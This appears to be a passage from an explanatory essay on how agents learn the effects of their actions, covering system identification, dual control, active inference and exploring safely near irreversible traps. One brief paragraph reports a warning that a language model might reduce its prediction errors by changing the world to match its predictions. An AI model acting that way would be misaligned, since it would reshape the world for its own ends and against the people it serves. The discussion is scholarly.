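| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 58 |

If b = 0, the unit has no effect and the room returns to its target on its own. If b = 2, only the unit prevents a runaway rise. Years of records from the running controller would not distinguish between these two cases.

The controller responds only to y, which is in the records, so there is no hidden confounder and P(s'|h,a) equals P(s'|h,do(a)) for the action taken. But the controller has only ever taken one action at each temperature, so the data lack coverage. *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) proves in general that if the inputs vary in fewer dimensions than they could, the dynamics are unidentifiable. In the room, adding 0.5 to a and 1 to b changes none of the outputs. *Identification of Disturbed Control Systems* (2019)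 points out that once an engineer has chosen the feedback rule, they have no freedom left to design the data.

Partial knowledge can make up for this. An engineer who already knew that b is 1 could work out from the same records that a is 1. More generally, *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) shows that ordinary feedback can produce data that is informative enough if the unknown parameters enter the equations in a known way and random disturbances reach the whole state. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) examines which part of a linear system a single experiment can determine when it can't determine the whole system. For the room, that part is a − 0.5b.

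Another solution is to change the rule. If the controller switches to u = −0.8·y for a while, the new data determine a − 0.8b. If that value is 0.2, subtracting it from the earlier 0.5 gives 0.3b = 0.3, so a and b are both 1.

### How much variation is enough

The agent can also keep its rule and add a small random amount d to each action, so that u = −0.5·y + d. The equation becomes

y(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·y(t) + b·d(t) + noise.

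Because d has nothing to do with the temperature or the noise, any relation between d and the next temperature must be due to b. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the added variation a standard deviation of δ, then after n steps the standard error of the estimate of b is approximately

σ / (δ·√n).

If the noise and the variation in the agent's action are both of size 1, 100 steps give a standard error of 0.1. If the agent makes the variation a tenth as large, it needs 10,000 steps for the same precision. At one step a minute, the experiment takes about a week instead of less than two hours.

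Gentle variation doesn't reduce the total disturbance either, if we measure it by squared deviations. With a = b = 1, the variation adds δ²/0.75 to the average squared deviation at each step. The total is about 133 whether the agent takes 100 steps with δ = 1 or 10,000 with δ = 0.1. Gentleness helps when harm occurs only beyond some limit, such as the temperature at which pipes freeze. It is a disadvantage if the system changes during the week.

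The pattern of the variation matters as well as its size. Engineers require an input signal to be *persistently exciting*, and *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives the usual definition. If D is a column of the signal's last n values, the signal is persistently exciting of order n when the matrix E[D·Dᵀ], which holds the average products of those values, is positive definite. This means that a weighted sum of the last n values is always zero only if every weight is zero.

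A signal set to +1 or −1 by coin flip at each step passes this test for every n. One that alternates between +1 and −1 passes for n = 1 but not for n = 2, because any two neighbouring values add up to zero. Suppose the heating unit acts partly at once and partly a step late, so that the signal contributes b₁·d(t) + b₂·d(t−1). Data from the coin-flip signal determine both b₁ and b₂, but data from the alternating signal determine only b₁ − b₂, because d(t−1) is always −d(t).

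*Recursive Experiment Design* also proves that, for the class of systems it studies, a probing signal of high enough order makes the data from a running controller informative enough to identify the system. It designs such signals under a limit on how much they may disturb the output. *On the notion of persistence of excitation for linear switched systems* (2011) studies systems that jump between several linear modes. It defines persistence of excitation so that the condition is necessary for any identification algorithm to be correct, which means better analysis of the data can't make up for an input that fails it.

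### Steering and probing at the same time

Adding random variation makes control slightly worse now but yields knowledge that improves it later. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this trade-off in a series of papers that began in 1960. He called it *dual control*, because the controller has to use the same action to steer the system and to learn about it.

A controller that ignores the value of learning can get stuck. Suppose it knows a, and has an estimate m of b with variance v. To make the expected square of the next deviation as small as possible, it should choose

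u = −a·m·y / (m² + v).

With a = m = 1, this gives u = −y if the controller is certain of b, −0.5·y if v = 1, and −0.2·y if v = 4. The action shrinks as uncertainty about b grows. Smaller actions also reveal less about b, so the uncertainty can persist and keep the actions small.

In an extreme case, b is known to be either 1 or −1, and the controller treats both as equally likely. Its estimate m is then 0, so it sets u = 0, learns nothing, and is in the same position at the next step. Suppose a = 1, the deviation is 10, and there is hardly any noise. The squared deviations over the next ten steps then add up to about 1,000. If the controller instead tries u = 1 once, the deviation becomes 11 or 9. This is slightly worse on average (an expected square of 101 instead of 100), but the result shows which way the unit works. The controller can then cancel the deviation, so the squared deviations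 add up to only about 101.

The better choice is obvious here, but in general a dual controller has to consider how each possible action would change its later beliefs and how it would then act on them. The number of possible beliefs grows so quickly that exact solutions exist only for small problems, and engineers rely on approximations.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Someone else could do all this probing and give the controller the records, as with the technician's coin-toss logbook. Testing the strong claim requires a different kind of experiment, in which two learners see the same things but only one of them acts. The best-known example is a study of kittens that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963.

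The experiment used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, and the other two had some earlier exposure to light while restrained. Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a striped drum, at opposite ends of a beam that turned on a central post. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other rode in a small carriage, and a mechanical linkage passed the walking kitten's movements on to it. Both therefore saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only one produced the movement by walking.

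The kittens that walked learned to stretch out their paws when someone carried them towards a surface, while their passengers did not. The researchers also placed each kitten on a platform between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one covered with glass. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 of their trials, while the passengers chose the two sides about equally often. But after 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the passengers also performed normally.

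The passengers differed from the walkers in more than whether they acted, so this supports the strong claim less than it seems to. They had no information about the walkers' motor commands, like a robot with a logbook that lists the state of the reservoir but not the position of the valve. Their own leg movements didn't change what they saw, so a passenger could learn from acting only that its steps had no effect, which was true in the carriage.

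Attention may also explain part of the result, since riding past the same stripes for three hours a day is monotonous. In the 1980s, the psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that could not walk around but could watch toy cars race around a track later avoided the deep side. If so, a kitten can learn to avoid a drop without walking, as long as something holds its attention.

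This explanation fits other findings less well. In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten could later guide its paws with the eye that had been open while it walked, but not with the other. General sluggishness therefore can't explain the deficit, although the kitten might still have paid less attention while riding. In a 1967 experiment, Hein and Held raised kittens that could not see their own forepaws. They stretched out their paws towards a broad surface but couldn't aim them at narrow prongs.

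These experiments support only a fairly specific version of the strong claim. Kittens can apparently learn to judge depth without walking, but to aim a paw they seem to need to see how it responds to their own commands. They can't learn this by watching another cat, because they have no access to the commands behind its movements. A robot can receive records of both the commands and the resulting movements from another robot with the same arm, so it may not need to act for itself.

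## How active inference values actions that are informative

Choosing actions by coin flip prevents hidden causes from influencing the choice, but it uses as many trials on what the agent already knows as on what it doesn't. An agent could choose its trials better if it could estimate beforehand how much it would learn from each action. Feldbaum's dual control does this exactly, but is practical only for small problems. Active inference requires less computation. It gives each plan a single score that adds expected learning to expected success.

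The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues built active inference around a *generative model*, the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations and how its actions change those states. To perceive, the agent adjusts its beliefs to lower its *variational free energy*. This is at least as large as the surprise of the observations (the negative logarithm of their probability under the model), and equals it when the beliefs are exactly those given by Bayes' rule. To plan, the agent must consider observations it hasn't made yet, so it uses *expected free energy*, which averages over the observations it predicts.

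### The formula and its parts

Write π for a plan, s for the hidden state it leads to and o for what the agent then observes. Q stands for the agent's beliefs and predictions. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, define the expected free energy of a plan as

G(π) = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P(o,s)],

where E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts if it follows π. The agent favours plans with a low G. P is an unusual probability here, because it expresses what the agent wants. Outcomes that the agent prefers have a high P.

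Two steps split G into its parts. The rules of probability let us write P(o,s) as P(o)·P(s|o). For P(s|o) we then use the belief about s that the agent itself would hold after observing o, which is Q(s|o,π). The result is

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)].

The first average is high when the predicted observations match the agent's preferences. The second is the *epistemic value* of the plan, which measures how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs about s. It is never negative, and it is zero only if no observation the agent considers possible would change those beliefs. It is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin flip provides ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

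Each part corresponds to an older theory. As Sajid and colleagues point out, an agent without preferences follows optimal Bayesian design, a statistical method for choosing the experiment expected to give the most information, while an agent without epistemic value maximises expected utility. In their simulated maze, the agents that maximised expected utility failed to visit a cue that would have shown them where to go.

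The agent may also be unsure about fixed quantities in its model, such as transition probabilities. If we call these θ and replace s with the pair (s,θ), the epistemic value becomes a sum:

E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)] + E[ln Q(θ|s,o,π) − ln Q(θ|s,π)].

The first term is information about the hidden state, and the second is *parameter information gain*, which is called novelty in the active inference literature. Roughly, an agent gains the first by looking and the second by trying things out. For example, a robot that shines a lamp on a gate learns whether the gate is open now, while a robot that presses a lever learns something about what pressing it does, which will still be useful tomorrow.

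Parameters can describe how states produce observations as well as how actions change states. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) therefore separates the information gain about each. Only the gain about how actions change states concerns controllable dynamics.

### What one press is worth

Suppose the robot finds a new lever and doesn't know how often pressing it opens the gate. It can store its beliefs as two counts, one for presses that worked and one for presses that didn't, both starting at 1. These starting counts represent imaginary trials, as the constant α does in Loxley's estimate. The counts define a *Beta distribution* over the unknown success rate p. With more than two possible outcomes, the equivalent is a *Dirichlet distribution*.

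At counts (1,1), every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the first press works, the counts become (2,1) and the probability density of p changes from 1 to 2p, so high rates become more likely than low ones. The size of this change is the average of ln(2p) under the new beliefs, which is ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats. A failure would change the beliefs by the same amount in the other direction, so the expected information gain from one press is 0.193 nats.

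The same figure can also be calculated, for any counts, as the robot's uncertainty about the result of the press minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if it knew p exactly. This is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 at (1,1) and 0.693 − 0.669 = 0.024 at (10,10). The robot predicts a 50% chance of success in both cases, so the result is equally hard to predict, but at (10,10) most of the unpredictability comes from the lever itself, and no number of presses will remove it. For large counts, the gain is about 1/(2N), where N is the sum of the two counts.

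Looking at the lever teaches the robot nothing about p, and leaves its counts unchanged, if its model doesn't connect how a lever looks with what it does. Suppose instead the model assumes that half of all levers are rusty, that rusty levers work 10% of the time, and that levers without rust work 90% of the time. A press would then yield 0.368 nats about whether the lever is rusty, while a clear look would yield 0.693 nats, which is all there is to learn about that. In this model, the robot learns more about what pressing does by looking at the lever than by pressing it. But those percentages must have come from someone who had pressed both kinds of lever or understood the mechanism.

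Another possible connection is the assumption that a lever responds in the same way whoever presses it. If the robot assumes this and watches a technician press the lever after a coin toss, it can update its counts as if it had pressed the lever itself, and it gains the same 0.193 nats. The formula measures how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs, whoever caused the observation. So although the formula often favours trying things out, it doesn't support the strong claim that the agent has to try them itself.

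### Removing curiosity piece by piece

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, used a simulated puzzle to test how much each kind of information gain contributes. They also added another kind, the expected information about which of several rival models is true.

The agent faces three balls, each of which is red, green or blue, and can look at only one at a time. It names a colour and learns whether its answer is correct. The colour of the centre ball determines which ball the answer has to match: red means the left ball, green the centre ball and blue the right ball. The agent doesn't know this rule, but it has a list of 81 candidate rules that includes the right one. Each trial lasts six time steps, and then the balls change colour. At first the agent has no preference between right and wrong answers, since both are informative. Once the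 odds on one rule exceed about nine million to one, it adopts that rule and starts trying to answer correctly.

Over 64 games, the complete agent needed 19.4 trials on average to settle on a rule, and its average score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was 150. Without information gain about models and parameters, it needed 28.5 trials and scored 89. Without any information gain it acted at random, failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games, and scored 51. The complete agent failed once, when it adopted a wrong rule after six trials.

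In a single game replayed with the same colours, the complete agent found the rule on trial 18. Without information gain about models, the agent still considered two rules plausible after 32 trials. Without information gain about parameters either, it could not distinguish two rules at all by then, and it had nearly adopted a wrong rule on trial 15. Friston and colleagues conclude that information gain about parameters is good at eliminating implausible rules, while information gain about models matters more towards the end, when few candidates remain. The evidence for this difference is thin, because the comparison over 64 games removed both kinds of information gain together.

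Every agent in the study acted and none only watched, so the study compares well-chosen actions with badly chosen ones. The agent learns by adding to a count each time a combination of ball colours, answer and feedback occurs, so an onlooker with the same model who saw every look, answer and result would end up with the same counts. The agent knew from the start how its movements changed where it was looking, and had to learn only which answers were correct.

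Friston and colleagues make a stronger claim in passing, that "one cannot learn to be curious". Their reason is that information gain depends on what the agent currently believes, so no fixed rule from observations to actions can track it. That is true if the rule uses only the latest observation. But an agent's beliefs depend on its history, so a rule that takes the whole history into account can track them. A recurrent network can learn such a rule through training on many tasks, as the agents of Dasgupta and colleagues did. (Whether a model can learn to experiment by imitation comes up later.)

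### When the reward for learning fades too quickly

Adding information to preferences requires a rate for converting one into the other, such as how many open gates are worth the 0.193 nats the robot would learn from a lever. According to Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, no fixed rate is right.

Their argument is that the reward for exploring shrinks faster than the error in the robot's estimate of the success rate. After N presses, the typical error is proportional to 1/√N, whereas the expected gain from another press is proportional to 1/N. For a lever that works half the time, the typical error falls from 0.05 after 100 presses to 0.005 after 10,000, while the gain falls from about 0.005 to 0.00005. The robot should keep exploring while its estimate might be wrong by enough to matter, but the reward for exploring becomes negligible much sooner.

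Suppose the robot has an old lever that it knows works 60% of the time and a new one that in fact works 80% of the time. It prefers an open gate to a shut one by 1 nat, so it scores each lever by adding the chance of success to the parameter information gain. The old lever scores 0.6. The table gives the new lever's scores, starting at counts (1,1).

| Results with the new lever | Estimated chance | Information gain | Chance + gain | Chance + √gain |
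|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.939 |
| one failure | 0.333 | 0.137 | 0.470 | 0.703 |
| two failures | 0.250 | 0.104 | 0.354 | 0.572 |

The robot tries the new lever first, because its score of 0.693 is higher than the old lever's 0.6. This press has a one in five chance of failing. If it fails, the new lever's score falls to 0.470, and the robot returns to the old lever for good, because pressing the old lever can't change either score. From then on it opens the gate 60% of the time instead of 80%. A larger fixed weight on information could still lead to the same result, but only after a longer unlucky run.

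Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen to any agent that always picks the highest-scoring action and gives parameter information gain a fixed weight. They construct a four-state problem in which such an agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of taking the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Its total losses therefore grow in proportion to time.

Most active inference agents choose actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, so they never abandon an action completely, but they also never stop making mistakes. Even if the robot has learned that the levers work 60% and 80% of the time, and has nothing left to learn, it will choose the worse one in 45% of its tries at this exchange rate. Valuing successes more highly would make it choose the better lever more often, but would also give information less influence.

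Information about states causes a different problem. If the agent can see its state directly, this term is its uncertainty about the next state, which may never go away. A lever that works exactly half the time scores 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193, even if the robot knows everything about it, while a lever that always works scores only 1. So the robot would prefer the unreliable lever forever. Machine learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a curious agent that keeps watching random static.

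### The square-root correction

Kandemir and Çelikok drop the information about states and take the square root of the parameter information gain. This changes 1/N to 1/√N, so the reward for exploring now shrinks at the same rate as the error. The conversion from nats to successes uses Pinsker's inequality. If two beliefs differ by D nats, their predictions of any quantity differ by at most the range of that quantity times √(D/2). For example, a difference of 0.02 nats can change the estimated chance that the gate opens by at most 0.1.

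With the square root, the robot tries the new lever again after one failure, because 0.703 is more than 0.6. It would still give up after two failures, which happens 4% of the time. The full formula prevents most such mistakes by multiplying the square root by twice the range of future values and by a factor that depends on how confident the agent needs to be. The agent's losses then grow only with the square root of time, except in rare cases whose probability the designer sets in advance.

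For a fixed goal, this only makes active inference about as good as existing methods. Kandemir and Çelikok's guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that works out how wrong its estimate might be for the goal it is pursuing. Their guarantee is also no better than what an agent can achieve by counting its visits to each state.

The correction helps when the goals themselves depend on the agent's data. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states and the agent has tried it 400 times. If the goal is to reach any of 50 states chosen beforehand, the agent's estimate of its chances is typically off by about 0.025, because overestimates for some states cancel underestimates for others. If the goal is instead to reach any of the states whose probabilities the agent has underestimated, the errors add up to about 0.2. Parameter information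 gain covers all 100 probabilities at once, so a bonus based on it allows for every possible goal. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus covers only goals that don't depend on the data, and Kandemir and Çelikok construct cases in which the algorithm stops choosing the best action. Animals that adjust their own targets for temperature or energy, and programs that set their own goals, may have goals that depend on their data.

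On the hardest problems in the paper, the wider protection makes the agent's losses larger than they would be for a fixed goal, by a factor of about the square root of the number of states. An agent can reduce this factor by treating past goals as evidence about the environment, but active inference takes goals as given and so can't use them this way.

The criticism has limits. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent can abandon the best action if parameter information gain is its only reward for exploring, but not if it also values information about states. They acknowledge that Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng showed in 2009 that a reward shrinking faster than 1/√N can fail. Kolter and Ng also showed that a reward of order 1/N performs almost as well as the best possible Bayesian strategy. The two findings are compatible because they use different standards. A Bayesian strategy has to do well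 on average over the environments the agent considers likely, and may do badly in some of them, while Kandemir and Çelikok want an agent that does well in every environment. They also disclose that AI systems found the counterexamples behind their negative results, so independent checking of the longer proofs would be useful, although the lever example doesn't depend on them.

### Versions that discourage learning

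In practice, researchers approximate the formula, and an approximation can change which actions score well. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, built agents from neural networks for the simple task of moving a shape around an image. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of choosing actions. Only the agents that maximised reward solved the task.

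One agent that minimised expected free energy seems to have picked "down" every time. One of its networks predicted the next hidden state, and another inferred that state from the next image. Its epistemic term favoured actions for which the two networks agreed. By moving down repeatedly, the agent became very good at predicting the result, which improved its score. It learned little about the other actions, and its predictions for them remained uncertain. An otherwise identical agent without the epistemic term kept moving left and right and succeeded.

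The agent did best by staying where it had nothing left to learn, which is close to the opposite of curiosity. This shows that an agent can have a term called epistemic value and still fail to explore. The result doesn't count against the original formula, in which an observation has epistemic value if it changes the agent's beliefs. Champion and colleagues regard the right definition of epistemic value for neural networks as an open question.

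Waldeck identifies another way curiosity can disappear. To keep calculations simple, active inference agents usually treat their beliefs about parameters as independent of their beliefs about states and observations. If the robot imagines pressing the lever under this assumption, the imagined result can't change what it believes about the lever, so the parameter information gain is exactly zero. Waldeck's method restores the dependence within each imagined step. In two small grid worlds where an agent had to learn its model to find the safe route, the planner using this method reached the goal in every episode, while simpler planners either stopped improving or took a risky route.

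The new method has its own inaccuracy, because it doesn't update the counts during an imagined plan. It would value ten presses of an untried lever at ten times 0.193, or 1.93 nats, although ten presses would provide only about 0.85 nats in total. The agent limits this error by replanning after every real step.

### How close the score comes to the best plan

A perfect planner would need no separate reward for information. The *Bayes-optimal policy* maximises expected reward while accounting for everything the agent will learn along the way, so it explores exactly when doing so increases expected reward over time. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses this policy as the standard for judging active inference.

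Wei compares a Bayes-optimal planner with a naive one that has the same rewards but plans as if it will never learn from future observations. The difference between their results is the value of information. An active inference agent predicts the future as the naive planner does but adds epistemic value to the reward, and Wei proves a bound on how much of the difference this can make up. The analysis also explains why the agents without epistemic value did badly in Sajid and colleagues' maze. They didn't take their own future learning into account when planning, as a Bayes-optimal agent does even though it too maximizes only utility.

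Wei assumes that the agent knows its model and is uncertain only about the state. We can still apply the comparison to the two levers by treating the new lever's success rate as a hidden state that never changes. With three presses left, the robot averages 1.783 openings if it tries the new lever first and 1.8 if it uses only the old one. With four presses left, it averages 2.433 and 2.4. A Bayes-optimal robot would therefore try the new lever only if it had at least four presses left. The epistemic value of the next press is 0.193 nats whether the robot has one press left or a thousand. That value is too high for the last press, when information is useless, and too low at the start of a long series, when the robot should keep trying the new lever after a single failure. The score for the next press also doesn't depend on whether the robot can undo it, which we discuss in the next section.

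Epistemic value is a useful approximation, but how good it is depends on the problem. Wei also shows that adding it can distract an agent from its task, because collecting information becomes rewarding in itself. The case for minimising expected free energy is weaker than its formal presentation makes it seem. According to Wei, the most widely accepted justification is still that this quantity is intuitive and resembles the variational free energy used in perception.

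### Whether the framework makes acting necessary

In *Generating Meaning* (2024), active inference proponents Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston argue that generative AI lacks a grounding that living things have. An organism needs a model that captures and controls the sensory consequences of its own actions, because its survival depends on them. It can constantly test this model by intervening in the world, which they consider essential for genuine understanding. A system that learns passively from text or images can't run such tests.

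Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov see less of a divide. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), they describe language models as atypical active inference agents. Such a model makes predictions, and its outputs affect the world when people read them. In their view, it lacks a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects. They expected this loop to close, and warned that a model might then reduce its prediction errors by changing the world to match its predictions. A language model that runs a program and reads the error message already has a short feedback loop within a single task.

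Pezzulo and colleagues are right that a passive learner can't seek out the observation that would decide between two of its hypotheses. Epistemic value plays no part in selecting its data. But the data may contain the results of other people's interventions, as the technician's logbook does, and written records describe a great many experiments. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that a passive learner could learn to predict what actions would do. If understanding requires more than that, the formula for expected free energy doesn't specify what.

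In the reservoir example, an action's epistemic value depends heavily on the model that the agent starts with. Suppose the robot considers the valve model and the river model equally likely. Watching the operator for another day has no epistemic value, because both models predict the same entries. Opening the valve at random would fill the reservoir with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.5 under the other, so a single trial has an epistemic value of about 0.102 nats. If the robot already knew from the layout of the pipes that the valve model was true, it would learn nothing from a trial about which model to believe.

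Now suppose the robot has never considered that the river might influence the operator, so it adds her record to its counts for what happens when the valve is open. After 100 open days, 90 of them with a full reservoir, the counts are (91,11). The robot then expects to gain only 0.005 nats of information if it opens the valve itself, so it sees almost no reason to experiment. If the river model is true, the robot will also believe that opening the valve fills the reservoir 89% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%.

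## Learning by acting when some actions cannot be undone

The robot would gain 0.193 nats of information from pulling an untried lever, whether the lever opens a gate or drops the robot down a shaft. If the robot doesn't yet know about the shaft, neither part of its score reflects the danger. The fall might damage the robot and would end its chance to learn about anything else in the workshop.

### Looking and altering

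Some informative actions carry little risk because they change only what the agent sees. A robot can turn its camera, switch on a lamp or simply wait. Write v for the robot's viewpoint and w for everything else. A *looking* action changes v, but w develops as it would have if the robot had waited:

p(w'|w,look) = p(w'|w,wait).

An *altering* action, such as pulling a lever that works, has a different distribution over w'.

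By watching, the robot can therefore fill in the rows of the transition table for waiting and for moving the camera. If it watches a closed gate for 100 minutes and the gate opens by itself in 10 of them, p(open|closed, wait) is about 0.1. The robot still can't estimate p(open|closed, pull) unless it sees somebody else pull the lever or its model already links a lever's appearance to its effect. Pulling the lever once gives it evidence about the row for pulling in the present state.

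*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) similarly distinguishes pausing to gather observations from manoeuvring to probe how a system responds. It proposes a single objective that trades off task reward, information gain and risk, and gives more weight to information when the agent knows too little to act safely.

In practice, looking can be hard to separate from other kinds of action. A rover may have to drive closer to a rock to see it, and get stuck in sand on the way. In such cases, whether the agent can get back to where it was matters more than whether its action counts as looking.

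### A control that works only once

A state that an agent can't leave is called an *absorbing state*. *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* (Loxley and Sommer, 2025) studies one of the smallest problems with such a state. The problem has two states and two controls, and the agent has 20 steps to learn what each control does in each state. We can picture a wheeled robot on a platform (state one) above a floor (state two). Control one drives the robot off the edge, and control two keeps it where it is. Once it is on the floor, neither control gets it back up.

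The robot counts transitions and estimates probabilities from the counts, as described in the first section, with α = 0.05. To decide what to try, it uses *predicted information gain*, a measure that Daniel Little and Friedrich Sommer proposed in 2013:

PIG(i,u) = Σ_j p̂_ij(u) · D(estimate after seeing j ‖ estimate now).

Here p̂_ij(u) is the current estimate of the probability of moving from i to j under control u, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The robot calculates how much each possible result would change the estimate, then averages these changes, weighted by the estimated probability of each result. This average resembles the parameter information gain of active inference, but it compares only the estimates before and after a result and ignores the uncertainty in them. As the number of trials N grows, it shrinks roughly as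 1/N², while the information gain shrinks roughly as 1/N.

At the start, every estimate is 50:50. A single trial of either control would move the estimate to about 95:5, a gain of 0.73 bits. After that, the predicted gain from repeating the trial is only 0.07 bits.

A greedy robot always picks the control with the highest predicted gain. On the first step, the two controls are tied. If the robot happens to pick control one, it drives off the edge and never learns what control two does on the platform. If it picks control two, the predicted gain from staying put drops to 0.07 bits while the predicted gain from driving off is still 0.73 bits, so it drives off on the second step.

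The robot can try driving off the platform only once, so it has 19 steps left for the other three rows, which are staying put on the platform and using each of the two controls on the floor. Splitting those steps evenly gives about six per row. The best plan is therefore to stay put for six steps, drive off on the seventh, and alternate between the two controls on the floor for the remaining 13.

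We can measure what is left to learn by summing, over the four rows, the divergence between the true probabilities and the estimates. This sum starts at 4 bits, and the best plan reduces it to about 0.1. The greedy robot ends with about 1.08 bits if it drives off first and 0.15 if it drives off second, so most of the loss comes from never having tried the safe control.

Loxley and Sommer found the six-step plan with a method called *rollout*. The agent simulates taking each available control and then following the greedy rule until time runs out. It adds up the predicted gains from each simulation and picks the control with the highest total. The robot needs this lookahead because it can't go back. An agent that could jump to any state at any time didn't need it, and in the two-state problem that agent learned the most of all.

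Small differences in knowledge can matter a great deal later. Loxley and Sommer added 98 further states that the robot never reaches from the platform, then gave it a task in which each step spent on the platform carries a penalty of 1, driving off carries a penalty of 2, and everything else carries none. Future penalties count for 1% less with each step, so staying forever adds up to 100, while driving off immediately adds up to 2. With 100 conceivable next states, a robot that has tried control two once estimates only a 17.5% chance that this control will keep it on the platform. After six trials, the estimate is 55%. The robot that had planned its exploration drove off. Robots that had explored greedily, at random or by jumping around stayed on the platform, because they expected control two to take them to a state with no penalty.

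*CIG* (2026) extends planning for information to larger problems. It scores each step of a trajectory by what the step would add to the existing data and the trajectory's earlier steps. This avoids counting the same discovery several times, as happens when ten presses of a lever are valued at ten times the value of the first.

### Keeping some controls back

Loxley gives the six-step plan a general form. The agent remains greedy, but the set of controls it may choose from changes with time:

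U_k(i) = the controls that don't lead directly into a restrictive state, if k < t_i;
U_k(i) = all controls, if k ≥ t_i.

Here k is the current step and t_i is a release time for state i. A restrictive state is one that limits later exploration, such as an absorbing state or a one-way passage. On the platform, the best rule withholds control one until step 7.

The rule also works in larger environments, such as a 5 × 5 maze with three traps, where the agent can try to move in four directions from each square. The agent has 100 rows to learn and starts with 464 bits of missing information. Given 400 steps, it stayed out of all three traps for 383 steps, then entered one and spent the remaining steps there. At the end, 143 bits were still missing. About 46 of them belong to the ten rows that involve the other two traps, which the agent could no longer reach.

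A second maze had no traps, but two one-way passages divided it into three regions. The agent spent 127, 113 and 160 steps in the three regions, close to the ideal 128, 112 and 160. It ended with 39.2 bits of information still missing. The same approach suits a driver who wants to learn how often parking spaces become free. Parking ends the search, so under the tuned rule the driver cannot park until step 56 of 80.

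In the first maze, the agent enters a trap on purpose. The policy avoids traps only because they stop the agent from collecting more data, and near the end little data would be lost. A designer who wanted to recover the robot would have to add that as a separate requirement.

The rule also depends on knowing which controls to withhold and for how long. Loxley's agent starts with only some facts about this, such as how many states and controls lead to traps. A search algorithm finds the settings by proposing many combinations of states, controls and release times, using the true dynamics to simulate exploration with each, and keeping those that gain the most information.

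The search has already sent simulated agents into the traps many times before the tuned policy begins its run. If a simulator that accurate exists, the agent could learn the transition probabilities by counting outcomes in it. (A later section covers whether simulated trials can replace real ones.) If the trial runs take place on the real system instead, somebody must be able to reset it, so the traps aren't really absorbing.

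A robot on the platform with no simulator might know that one of its two controls leads to a trap but not which one. It has an even chance of driving off the platform immediately when it first tries a control. If it survives, it knows which control to hold back and can follow the best plan from there. Loxley's results therefore show what good exploration looks like around traps and give a standard for judging other methods, but they don't show how an agent could recognise a trap on its first visit.

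### Working outwards from a safe control

To avoid a trap it has never entered, an agent needs an assumption that connects what it has tried with what it hasn't. The usual one is smoothness, meaning that similar controls have similar effects.

Suppose a drone's thrust has settings from 0 to 100, and the chance of a safe flight changes by at most one percentage point per setting. Setting 10 is known to be 99% safe. If the designer requires 90%, the drone may try any setting from 10 up to 19. If setting 19 is also found to be 99% safe, the drone may continue to 28. With a requirement of 98%, it could advance only one setting at a time. If it reaches a setting whose safety is exactly at the required level, it can't go further in that direction, even if some settings farther on are perfectly safe.

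Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, turn this idea into a method with guarantees. The agent starts with at least one control known to be safe, and at least one known to end in a region from which someone can reset the system. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Run the chosen control many times and record how the system moves.
2. Update three models, which predict the motion, the chance of staying safe and the chance of ending where a reset is possible. Each prediction has an uncertainty that grows with distance from the controls already tried.
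3. Keep only controls that meet the safety and reset requirements even on a pessimistic reading of the predictions.
4. Of these, pick the one with the most uncertain prediction.

The agent stops when it is no longer very uncertain about any of the permitted controls. If the dynamics are smooth enough and the agent runs each control enough times, then with high probability every control it tried met the requirements.

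Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle moving on a plane with a patch of strong turbulence. After 1,000 rounds, they compared the predicted safety of 1,000 controls with the true values. The first column gives the highest chance they allowed, at any moment, of the vehicle being outside the safe region. They set the same limit on its chance of failing to reach the reset region.

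| Allowed chance of failure | Mean squared error in predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| no limit | 0.002 |

Stricter limits also slowed the growth of information throughout the run, and could stop exploration altogether within one region of safe controls. The error of 0.70 is less serious than it looks, because much of it probably comes from treating untested but safe controls as unsafe. The model is designed so that predicted safety falls towards zero far from any tested control. The guarantee covers only the controls that the agent has certified.

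A bigger concern is that a 10% limit could allow the vehicle to be outside the safe region at a given moment in 20 out of 200 runs of one control. This may be acceptable if the drone lands in a net, but not if it crashes. Irreversible failures call for a far smaller limit, and exploration is slowest when the limit is that small.

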